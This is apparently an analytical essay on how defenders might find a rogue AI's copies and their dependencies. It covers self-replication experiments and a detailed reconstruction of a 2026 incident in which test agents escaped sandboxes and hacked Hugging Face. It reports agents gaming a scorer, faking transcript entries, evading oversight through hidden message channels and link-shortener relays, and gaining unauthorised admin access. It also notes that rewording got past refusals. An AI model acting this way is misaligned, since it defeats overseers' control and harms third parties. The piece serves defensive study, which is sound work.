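# Finding a rogue AI's copies and what they depend on

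## What would defenders have to find?

A rogue AI acts against the wishes of its developer and operators and no longer obeys them. If it runs only on its developer's own computers, the developer can switch them off. It is harder to stop if it runs on machines that the developer does not own and may not know about. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases an emergency plan on the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control: one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Whether it is costly or impossible depends partly on whether anyone can find the system.

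Nobody has yet reported an AI that keeps itself going in this way. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in October 2026 that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton, 2026). There have been smaller incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Willison, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that stores and distributes AI models, to look for the answers to its test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents of its own. It reached two of the three affected organisations, and according to IT Brief New Zealand neither had noticed anything. Anthropic found these incidents because it had logs to search, but a rogue AI on somebody else's servers would leave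 its developer no such logs.

A trained model is stored as a file of learned numbers called its weights, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. "Copy" can mean a running instance of the model or a stored set of weights from which one could start. The difference matters to a searcher because a running copy draws power and exchanges data, while a stored one sits idle on a disk. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that scatters its weights across consumer devices before the authorities contain it, then starts up again when they relax the emergency measures.

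An agent is a model connected to tools so it can take actions such as running commands. The harness is the software that connects them, and it can run on a different computer from the weights. A host is any computer running a copy or software that a copy controls, so a host may hold no weights. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* covers an experiment in which Anthropic gave three instances of one Claude model conflicting jobs on the same software, and the agents ended up releasing self-replicating programs against each other. Those programs were not copies of Claude, so cleaning one off a machine would remove a host but no copies of the model.

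The footprint is every host, account, stored file and communication channel a rogue AI uses. A dependency is anything whose loss would stop a copy from working, such as electricity, a hosting account or a network link. Each copy has its own dependencies, and two copies of the same model on different continents may share only their weights.

Defenders would have to find out where the copies run, what they depend on, and who or what is behind a given attack. These questions are easy to confuse, but answering one can leave the others open. Investigators could find a server running a copy and still not know who pays for the server, or whether a second copy would take over if it went offline. They could trace an attack to a rented machine and still not know whether an AI chose the target or followed a criminal's instructions.

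Suppose a rogue AI threatens to disable a power grid. If all its copies run on servers powered by that grid, carrying out the threat would also stop the AI once the backup generators ran out of fuel. The threat is more credible if the AI has copies on another grid, because it would then lose little. The message would read the same in both cases, so defenders can't judge how credible it is without knowing where the copies run.

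### Three ways a rogue AI could run

An agent can do a great deal of damage without having any model weights. Its harness can run on an ordinary computer, because the heavy computing happens in the data centre of a company that hosts the model. The harness sends text to the model over the internet and acts on the reply. Defenders would have to find the account or access key the agent uses to reach the model. This is the easiest arrangement to stop, because the company has records of the requests and can refuse to answer them, provided someone there notices that one of its many customers is a rogue agent. An agent with accounts at two companies would keep working if it lost one of them.

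The largest models more or less have to run this way or close to it. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and that models of that size need data centres, where their developers can more easily watch them and shut them down.

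The search is harder when the weights themselves have escaped. A rogue AI could put them on servers that it rents or on servers that it has broken into. A cloud provider can see the customer account and payment behind a rented server. A hacked server has neither, and the person best placed to notice is its rightful owner, who may not be looking. Either way, defenders have to find every server and every stored set of weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the safety group Palisade Research, reports that a copy in its experiments needed nothing from the machine it came from once the transfer had finished, so shutting down the original would not have affected its descendants. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that instances a company believes it has decommissioned may keep running as a "shadow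 population", still attributable to the company but overseen by no one.

The remaining possibility is a small model on many ordinary machines. Developers publish the weights of many such models for anyone to download, so no company controls where they run. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report that a model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model working on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. They also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, each of which cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory, too little to hold the model alone. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that speed, a thousand tokens, or a page or two of text, takes about 43 minutes.

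That is very slow, and a small model is also less capable. The AI's advantage would be the number of devices it ran on. Defenders would be looking for thousands of them in homes and shops, each with a faint trace and an owner who doesn't know about the problem, and there would be no central point to switch off.

Real cases could mix these arrangements, which can help defenders. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), Zhou and Freeman tested copying between devices too small to run the model directing the work, so the model ran on a separate server. In a real outbreak built like that, the many small hosts would all depend on one server, and removing it would presumably halt the spread.

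### Size, copying time and power

How visible a copy is depends first on how big it is, and the sum is simple. Multiply the number of parameters by the bits used to store each one, and divide by 8 to get bytes. A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each comes to

10¹² × 8 ÷ 8 = 10¹² bytes, or 1 TB.

Sending it means moving 8 × 10¹² bits. This takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, over a link that carries 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second. A 10-gigabit link, which is ordinary inside a data centre, cuts this to 13 minutes.

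To run at a useful speed, the weights have to fit in the memory of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, with room left for the text the model is working on. No single GPU holds a terabyte, but Nvidia's DGX B200, a server with eight GPUs, has 1,440 GB of GPU memory, so one server would be enough. According to its specification, it draws at most about 14.3 kW, roughly the average use of a dozen American homes. A 5-trillion-parameter model at the same precision would take up 5 TB. It would need at least four of these servers, which together draw up to about 57 kW, and would take 11 hours to send over the 1-gigabit link.

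The weights of a model with 30 billion parameters take up 15 GB when each parameter is stored at 4 bits, a common way of shrinking models that reduces their quality somewhat. They cross the same link in two minutes and fit on one gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory and draws up to 575 W.

Actual file sizes differ a little from the formula's predictions. The Palisade team's largest model had 122 billion parameters and weights of about 119 GB, close to 8 bits per parameter. Saxton put a 1-billion-parameter model, shrunk to 4 bits per parameter, on the small computer that controls some of the lights at home. The formula predicts 500 MB, but the file was 768 MB, probably because such files store some numbers at higher precision. A 30-billion-parameter file that exceeded its predicted size by the same proportion would still fit on the gaming card.

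The two models differ by a factor of about 65 in size and 25 in power. Copying the larger one means sending about a terabyte, which would stand out at a company that never sends that much data. The smaller one is about fifteen gigabytes, less than many video games, so its transfer would be easier to miss.

### What each need leaves behind

A copy has to get everything it needs from somewhere, and someone can usually see it happen. The table uses the two models above. Its hourly prices are based on those Air and colleagues give, $5 to $8 for two H100 GPUs and $1 to $2 for one A100 (both are Nvidia data-centre chips, with 80 GB of memory in these tests). Holding a terabyte in memory would take at least thirteen H100s, which in practice means two servers of eight.

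| Need | 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 30 billion parameters, 4 bits | Who could see it | Innocent activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1 TB of GPU memory, plus working room | 15 GB, plus working room | Cloud provider; the server's owner | Any firm running its own AI model; at the small end, gaming and video editing |
| Power | Up to about 14 kW | Up to about 0.6 kW | Data-centre operator; for a home machine, the householder's meter | Any busy server; a gaming computer or a small heater |
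| Bandwidth | 1 TB for each new copy | 15 GB for each new copy | Network operators; owners of the machines at both ends; the website, if the weights come from a public one | Backups, model downloads, film and game downloads |
| Money | About $40–64 an hour to rent | About $1–2 an hour to rent; nothing on a hijacked machine | Cloud provider, bank, payment company or cryptocurrency exchange | A start-up or a university group renting GPUs |
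| Accounts | Hosting, payment, perhaps email | Possibly none | The company that issued the account | Ordinary customers, and the automated accounts many firms use |

A month of continuous running on the sixteen H100s would cost roughly $29,000 to $47,000. That money has to come from somewhere, and someone would have a record of the payments. The small model on its single rented A100 costs perhaps $700 to $1,500 a month. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the links between AI and cryptography, describes agents that have cryptocurrency wallets, social media accounts and access to outside services. Defenders would have to find these as well as the servers, and these may be easier to freeze than the servers.

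Who sees a trace matters as much as whether the trace exists. An electricity company can measure how much power a data centre uses, but a single 14 kW server is only about one part in 7,000 of a site drawing 100 MW. A data centre operator with a meter on the rack is better placed to notice it. A bank can see a payment to a cloud provider, but not what the server is doing. No one listed in the table's fourth column can see the whole of any row.

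The last column is the most worrying. Air and colleagues list the signals that their own copying agents gave off: large file transfers, unusual patterns of GPU use, newly started model-serving software and network scanning. But they note that big model transfers and GPU servers answering requests are routine wherever people work with AI. The agents also moved the weights and set up the copy differently from run to run, so defenders could not rely on a fixed pattern. Defenders can spot the traffic, but to tell that it comes from a rogue AI, they usually also need to know something about what the machine should be doing.

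### Can a model copy itself?

This matters only if models can spread without help. The evidence that they can has changed quickly, and most early work tested the skills this requires separately.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a benchmark called RepliBench in 2025. Its 20 evaluations, each a family of tasks, cover four stages: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting hold of weights, installing them on a new machine, and staying there. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing know-your-customer checks, in which a provider verifies who its customer is. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reports that on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The models did best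 at getting money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves and keep their access afterwards. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that identity checks in particular held back the models in the original RepliBench study.

Scores on separate tasks are weak evidence of whether a model could complete the whole sequence. If a model had a 60% chance of passing each of four stages, and the chances were independent, it would pass all four about 13% of the time. AISI also stressed that its tasks were simplified, and in late 2025 it thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

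Another 2025 study, by Pan and colleagues, pointed the other way. A 32-billion-parameter open model copied itself in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it direct access to the target machine. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares these two studies, rates one "weakly plausible" and the other "weakly implausible" as evidence of autonomous replication, and finds a substantial gap between doing the component tasks and replicating under realistic constraints. That is a fair reading of the 2025 work, but Palisade's May 2026 study closed much of the gap by combining the break-in and the copying in one run.

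Air and colleagues put an agent in one isolated environment on a GPU server and a deliberately vulnerable web application in another. One prompt told the agent to break into the second environment and install a working model and harness there. No human helped, and a run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. Claude and GPT models cannot access their own weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI hold, so those agents copied an open model from the Chinese Qwen family instead.

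| Model | Weights it copied | Runs it did not refuse | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0 | 0% |
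| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 16 | 33% |

The rates exclude refusals, and there were many. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it succeeded in 7% of all attempts. I don't find the refusals reassuring, and neither do the researchers. They found that rewording the task often got past a refusal, and they note that further training can remove refusals from an open model altogether.

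The second column shows that Claude Opus 4.6 left behind a working copy of a different company's model in 81% of its runs. An investigator who found one of these copies would correctly identify it as Qwen but learn nothing from it about which model had done the hacking.

The copies could also copy themselves. In the isolated environments, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% on the first machine to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. The team also set up four ordinary virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first. It spread to the other three in 2 hours 41 minutes, a little under an hour each. For comparison, Air and colleagues cite a figure from the security firm Mandiant that companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion.

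The targets were easy, though. Each had one simple weakness, no firewall or intrusion detection, and login details stored where real applications rarely keep them. The prompt also named the target. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new host would give the intruder away. He is probably right about a well-monitored office network. The objection is weaker for a site that moves AI models around all day, and it weakens further as the models shrink. At 4 bits per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter model that crossed three continents would be under 14 GB.

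All of these agents were also following instructions. The Palisade study measured whether models can copy themselves, not whether they would choose to. Air and colleagues report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations.

Two later experiments used cheaper hardware. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself) driven by a model that needs only one GPU. It spread across an isolated test network of varied machines. Single break-in attempts often failed, but the surviving copies kept trying until an attempt worked. Clark gives success rates for a worm with the same three steps: about 80% at spotting a weakness, 53% at exploiting it and 88% at copying itself with the help of ready-made tools. Multiplied together, these rates give about 37% for a complete attack.

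Zhou and Freeman's work for Anthropic, published in October 2026, covered household devices. On a closed network of eight cloud machines imitating Android devices, an open model called GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the full sequence. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect one to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and replicators that carry their own small weights to be possible soon after. They expect the number of such replicators to take days to double.

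Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that the experiment "was engineered to succeed", Nolan reports. The devices asked for no login, and the researchers' own software launched the agents and told them to spread. Zhou and Freeman concede the point about logins and call their result an upper bound. The test gives some evidence that the copying itself no longer requires a frontier model, but it falls well short of showing that rogue AI is about to spread widely through gadgets. In all three of the 2026 experiments the researchers supplied the machines, so the search for victims remains largely untested. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding GPU servers that are both reachable and open to attack.

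## How were the agents that broke into Hugging Face traced?

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face led to the closest thing yet to a real search for AI agents attacking without permission. Two companies each had part of the evidence, and for a week after the attack ended, neither knew the other was investigating the same agents.

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. It had put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from the other agents. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and many discovered that they could all write to the server from which they fetched software packages, an internal copy of a product called Artifactory. They used it to exchange messages and found a way through it to the internet. Between July 11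 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face's production systems because they thought the company might hold material about the test.

### What Hugging Face knew

Hugging Face shut the intruder out on July 13 and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later. According to the disclosure, the intruder entered through the system that processes uploaded datasets, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. It carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion, apparently using a harness built for security research, but it did not know which model drove the system.

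It guessed that the agents ran on either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open model with no restrictions. Neither guess was right. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released, so outsiders had no samples of its behaviour to compare with the attack, and no customer account was linked to its use.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by using AI to sift its security alerts, then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. Encouragingly, the agents did in hours what would usually take days. The commercial models Hugging Face tried first refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator pasting in attack commands from an attacker. It switched to the open model GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own hardware.

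Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction on July 27. It covers about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 UTC on July 13, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs that the agents had left on a code sandbox. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals: 3,779 actions on July 9, 1,135 on July 10, 7,677 on July 11, 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. More than a quarter of the actions therefore date from before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. The company's own servers could hardly have recorded most of those, so it could see that far back only because the agents had left their logs behind.

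An early clue pointed to OpenAI. On July 10, Hugging Face's systems turned some of the agents away as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). But OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so requests from its servers had an obvious innocent explanation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research.

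### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI had been getting warnings for weeks. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board, along with instances of forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's August 26 technical report. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which ones answer. Responders correctly traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

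A week later the agents' traffic crashed the package server. On July 5 responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories (storage folders for software) and add-ons that could run commands. Together these showed that the agents had administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement, which came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. The cyber tests resumed on July 7, and at 00:06 UTC on July 8 agents were on the internet again.

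So by July 5 OpenAI understood fairly well what was happening inside its own network, including which test the agents belonged to, where they met and which server they controlled. It used this information to fix a server. OpenAI writes that its incident response leaders did not see the significance of the message board at the time, and it accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Wijk and colleagues searched the records for agents that thought of warning a human about what the others were doing, and found between three and six, none of which gave a warning.

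On July 17, after reading about the break-in, OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed any OpenAI data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this under July 16.)

The alert that finally led OpenAI to the Hugging Face attack came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, six days after the attack had ended. It flagged unusual requests to the system that controls logins and permissions, and nothing about it suggested a link to Hugging Face. The requests came from a separate incident in which other agents, some of them running on a different unreleased model, were taking over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

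### How the two investigations met

OpenAI's account of July 19 and 20 is detailed enough to follow the chain of evidence from one company to the other.

1. Responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and began stopping all such runs at 17:37 UTC on July 19.
2. They found that agents in an earlier run had stolen a key for issuing administrator passes to the package server. A file on an outside storage service had played a part in the theft. OpenAI does not name the service and calls it Organization 1.
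3. The file led them to a single user's account at Organization 1, where agents had been keeping stolen credentials, attack programs and results. OpenAI preserved the files.
4. On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could rotate them, meaning replace them so that the old ones stopped working.
5. Hugging Face answered that it had already rotated two of them while dealing with its own break-in.
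6. Hugging Face had also come across the hostname (the network name) of OpenAI's package server in its investigation, and the same account at Organization 1.

The hostname was the strongest of the three matches. It belonged to a server inside OpenAI's research network, so unless somebody had planted it, something on that network had been involved. The credentials alone showed only that the two incidents might be the same, since two unconnected thieves can steal the same password, and some of the Hugging Face credentials that the agents used were already public. The shared account had a similar weakness, because its login details had also leaked, and the agents had found them in an archive of a public text-sharing site. Together, the three matches made coincidence unlikely, and OpenAI told the public on July 21.

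The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on July 11, and it took nearly nine days from then to establish whose they were. Once they had been linked to OpenAI, it was much easier to work out who had done what, because OpenAI had transcripts of its agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and colleagues used these transcripts to estimate that about 95% of the agents involved were instances of the unreleased research model and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells to the public. Hugging Face could not have worked out these shares from its own logs.

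### How big the footprint was

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, and posted more than 70,000 messages and files, Wijk and colleagues report. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. In the first hours of July 20 OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also shut down six groups of containers that agents had started. (A container is a packaged program that runs separately from others on the same machine.)

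That was only the part on OpenAI's own network. The agents had also spread their work across other companies' services.

| Place | Owner | What the agents did there | Who could have seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sandboxes and package server | OpenAI | Ran, and shared messages, tools and credentials | OpenAI |
| Production systems, including 41 workers that process datasets | Hugging Face | Ran commands and collected credentials and data | Hugging Face |
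| Public datasets on Hugging Face's website | Hugging Face and its users | Left commands for the compromised workers and picked up results | Hugging Face; anyone who opened them |
| A container on the cloud service Modal | A Modal customer | Ran code and relayed requests | The customer, perhaps Modal |
| A storage account at Organization 1 | A user whose login had leaked | Stored attack programs, credentials and results | The user, Organization 1 |
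| Link shorteners, text-sharing sites and similar tools | Various companies | Relayed requests and stored pieces of scripts | The companies; anyone who found the links |

The public datasets served as the control channel, carrying instructions to the compromised workers and results back to the agents. The agents and workers never contacted each other directly, so a list of the addresses the workers had contacted would have led an investigator back to Hugging Face's own website.

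Of the six places in the table, only the sandboxes and the package server held running agents. The others held tools, stolen data or machines that ran the agents' commands. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised servers, but even cleaning all of its servers would not have stopped any of the agents.

Parts of the footprint also remained after the agents that made them had stopped. One agent left a small program running that posted a message about three and a half hours after the last entry in that agent's transcript. More seriously, agents in the July attack left key material in the package server's storage. On July 19, after those agents had been stopped, agents from a different test, running on the other unreleased model, found the key material and used it to make themselves administrators.

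### How the map kept changing

By July 23, OpenAI staff had reported shutting down everything that used the research model's family and locking down the weights. On July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On July 29 it found that it had missed a checkpoint (a version saved during training) from the research model's family, which was still handling a little traffic, and shut it down. OpenAI needed six more days to find this copy even though it owned the computers, had trained the model and had brought in the security firm CrowdStrike. Defenders looking for copies on strangers' computers would have none of those advantages.

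The list of third parties involved in the attack also grew. On July 28 Willison (2026) quoted a statement to Reuters from Akshat Bubna, Modal's technology chief. Bubna said that a customer had published an entry point that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes, and that nobody had compromised Modal's own platform. The next day OpenAI (2026) added a note to its original announcement that it was still working with CrowdStrike and others to check what the models had done to third parties. The August report added the account at Organization 1 to the list. It also disclosed that in May agents had used exposed credentials to set up a repository and relays on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but its agents had been using Hugging Face's services without permission six weeks before the break-in.

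OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, but later came to see its cause as models resorting to forbidden strategies on hard tasks, according to its page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which it updated from July to September. It still ranks the incident as the most severe of its kind that it has found. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues think that most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, since many had already decided that their tasks were impossible.

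These revisions don't mean that the earlier statements were careless, and a first map that claimed to be complete would have been worse. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's first notice, which left the effect on customers open, had the right level of certainty for July 16.

### What the investigators' data missed

At the end of July, OpenAI invited Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt to study what the agents had done and why. They worked at its offices for six days over three visits. For the first two visits, they relied on about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or of the weaknesses the agents had used.

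To see how much this covered, they took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Of 15 messages about Hugging Face, they could trace only 3. OpenAI searched harder and found 6. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts found by searching for known signs of the attack covered roughly 30% of the activity.

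For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler method and pulled the transcript of every ExploitGym agent that had touched the main board, which brought the total to about 1,300. Wijk and colleagues sampled another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them. They linked another six to a particular agent and could not trace the last one. If the transcripts had come from the agents behind only 95% of the messages, a sample of 100 would have contained at most one miss about 4% of the time, so their estimate of "well over 95%" is reasonable. They estimated that the transcripts captured a slightly smaller share of the activity, just over 90%, because many had gaps or stopped early.

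However, the sample and the list of agents both came from the message board, so the test shows only that the investigators had identified nearly every agent that posted there. It could not have detected a group of agents that communicated somewhere else. Wijk and colleagues know of other channels: an earlier board on the same server, files on outside services, and Hugging Face datasets. They believe these carried a small minority of the traffic, but they base this on the same transcripts.

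The transcripts were not wholly reliable. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they worked out how to fake the commands and results shown there. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained fakes. All the fakes that investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not a human investigator. The agents also tried to rewrite older entries, but seem to have failed. Still, the investigators' first scan for deception missed the faked results entirely, and they can't rule out subtler ones. Because Hugging Face's evidence came from outside OpenAI's network, investigators can use it to check the transcripts.

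The material was also far too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. This used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. They caught the model making mistakes and judging the agents it was reading about too charitably. They never caught it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

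### The evidence left in public

In September a different group found part of the agents' footprint without access to either company, as Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes. Three of its authors work at a start-up called Parse, and on September 11 they learned that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product in June. They thought the agents might also have used public services that scan web links, so they searched those services and found a scan of a dozen shortened links. Each link held a fragment of code and the address of the next link. Together, the fragments formed a script for scanning Hugging Face's internal network. A second chain of links mentioned OpenAI's package server.

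They then collected the millions of addresses the link shortener had from the period of the attack, and in two weeks decoded more than 80,000 scripts and other pieces of data. The agents had created almost a million links. The group contacted Hugging Face on September 21, and the company confirmed that the material matched its own findings and that it had already revoked the exposed credentials. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link shorteners but didn't know about this list of links, which had been open to anyone for more than two months.

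Hugging Face described the contents as duplicates of material it already had, so the find may not have changed its understanding of the attack much. But it showed that the clean-up was incomplete, because a large store of the agents' material was still on a public website after both companies had finished their main investigations with help from outside experts. It came to light only after three people at a start-up learned that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product and began looking through public scans of web links.

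The links contain scripts that agents tried to run, but they don't prove that the scripts worked. The group had not decoded everything, and it removed details of Hugging Face's systems from the published data at the company's request, so outsiders cannot check all of its findings. The group also reports that agents tried to delete traces of their work, while Wijk and colleagues found little sign in the transcripts that agents were thinking about human investigators. These findings can both be true, because an agent might delete files out of habit or to get past an automatic check.

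The public links reveal much of what the agents sent out, but the message board and the transcripts were on OpenAI's private server. Nobody could have counted 1,200 agents, or learned why they joined in, from the links alone. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis for Cisco's security group Talos, calls the swarm's activity "fully traceable through public records", which is too strong if it covers the whole incident.

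### How independent was the check?

METR's access was arguably too restricted. OpenAI chose the dates, from June 26 to July 13, and provided all the data. It could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators could ask for more data but could not take it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the research model, which OpenAI had by then encrypted and withdrawn.

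Wijk and colleagues disclose all this themselves. They took no payment except the computing credits, and they say they marked every other place where OpenAI removed something important to their conclusions. They praise OpenAI for sharing more each time they asked, and the rise in coverage from 30% to over 90% supports that praise. They also admit they worried that a harsh experience would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. This worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their findings.

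The investigation's scope is a bigger obstacle to mapping the agents' footprint than the redactions are. The agreement excluded how far the security breach had gone, whether agents had used the board to attack anyone else, and how well OpenAI had investigated. It also excluded everything after July 13, including the agents gaining administrator control of a cluster inside OpenAI on July 19. The investigators provide good independent evidence about how the agents behaved, but the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI and the advisers it hired to judge whether OpenAI found the whole footprint.

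### Did any weights leave?

The worst outcome would have been an agent copying a model's weights to a computer outside OpenAI. OpenAI says it moved the research model's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed copies from where researchers had kept them, and started changing the encryption keys. It does not say whether a copy was already outside the company, or whether anyone checked.

The agents probably did not take any model weights, though they had worrying access. On July 19 they read 956 entries from the service where OpenAI keeps passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of its own monitoring tool. But they were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI's report describes no attempt to take weights. The likely size of the weights also makes theft less likely. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives is a 731 MB dataset, which the agents brought in from outside. OpenAI has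 not published the size of the research model, but a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter would be nearly 1,400 times as large. This is a judgement based on motive and size, and Dubach rightly warns that finding no bulk transfer in the logs someone reviewed does not prove that nothing got out.

### What changes without an operator

These agents acted against OpenAI's wishes, but they ran on its computers, so OpenAI could stop them whenever it decided to, while Hugging Face could not. When Hugging Face revoked their credentials on July 13, the agents still running at OpenAI found that things had stopped working. One assumed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

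OpenAI may have slowed the attack by accident. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that had done the most to coordinate the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but they don't know what it was. OpenAI did not yet know about the break-in, so this can't have been a response to it. Activity on the board had already dropped a lot by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

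If the same agents had been running on rented or hijacked servers, with their own copy of the weights, Hugging Face would still have had its logs, the storage account and a hostname. The hostname would have led to a hosting company, or to the owner of a hacked machine who might not know about the hack. There would have been no list of tests to cancel and probably no transcripts to search. Nobody would have contacted Hugging Face on July 20 with matching credentials.

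## Can AI chips be tracked to where they are?

Large models run only on certain chips, and a few companies design nearly all of them. If defenders had the address of every suitable chip, they would know which buildings to search for a rogue AI's copies. No such list exists, but governments have started to collect parts of one, mainly to keep advanced chips out of China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states track chips to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states. The tools therefore mostly check whether a chip has left the place where its buyer was allowed to use it.

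### Records and inspections

The easiest evidence to get is the sales record. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, knows which server maker or cloud company bought each batch, and exporters need a US licence to send the best chips to some countries. But a record of the first sale goes out of date as soon as the buyer resells. A chip registry would deal with this by listing each chip's serial number, owner and address, and requiring owners to report every transfer. There are few technical obstacles to this. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the tools that governments would need to stop dangerous AI work. It gives its top grade for readiness to tracking shipments through makers and distributors, and to periodic inspections of data centres.

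Inspections are needed because owners can report falsely. An inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of all of them. If a tenth of the chips in a hall are missing, checking 30 serial numbers picked at random from the register will reveal at least one missing chip about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). This works only if the owner can't prepare for the visit. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, rightly objects that the main US bill on the subject calls for "periodic" inspections, when they should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are.

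### Locating a chip by timing its reply

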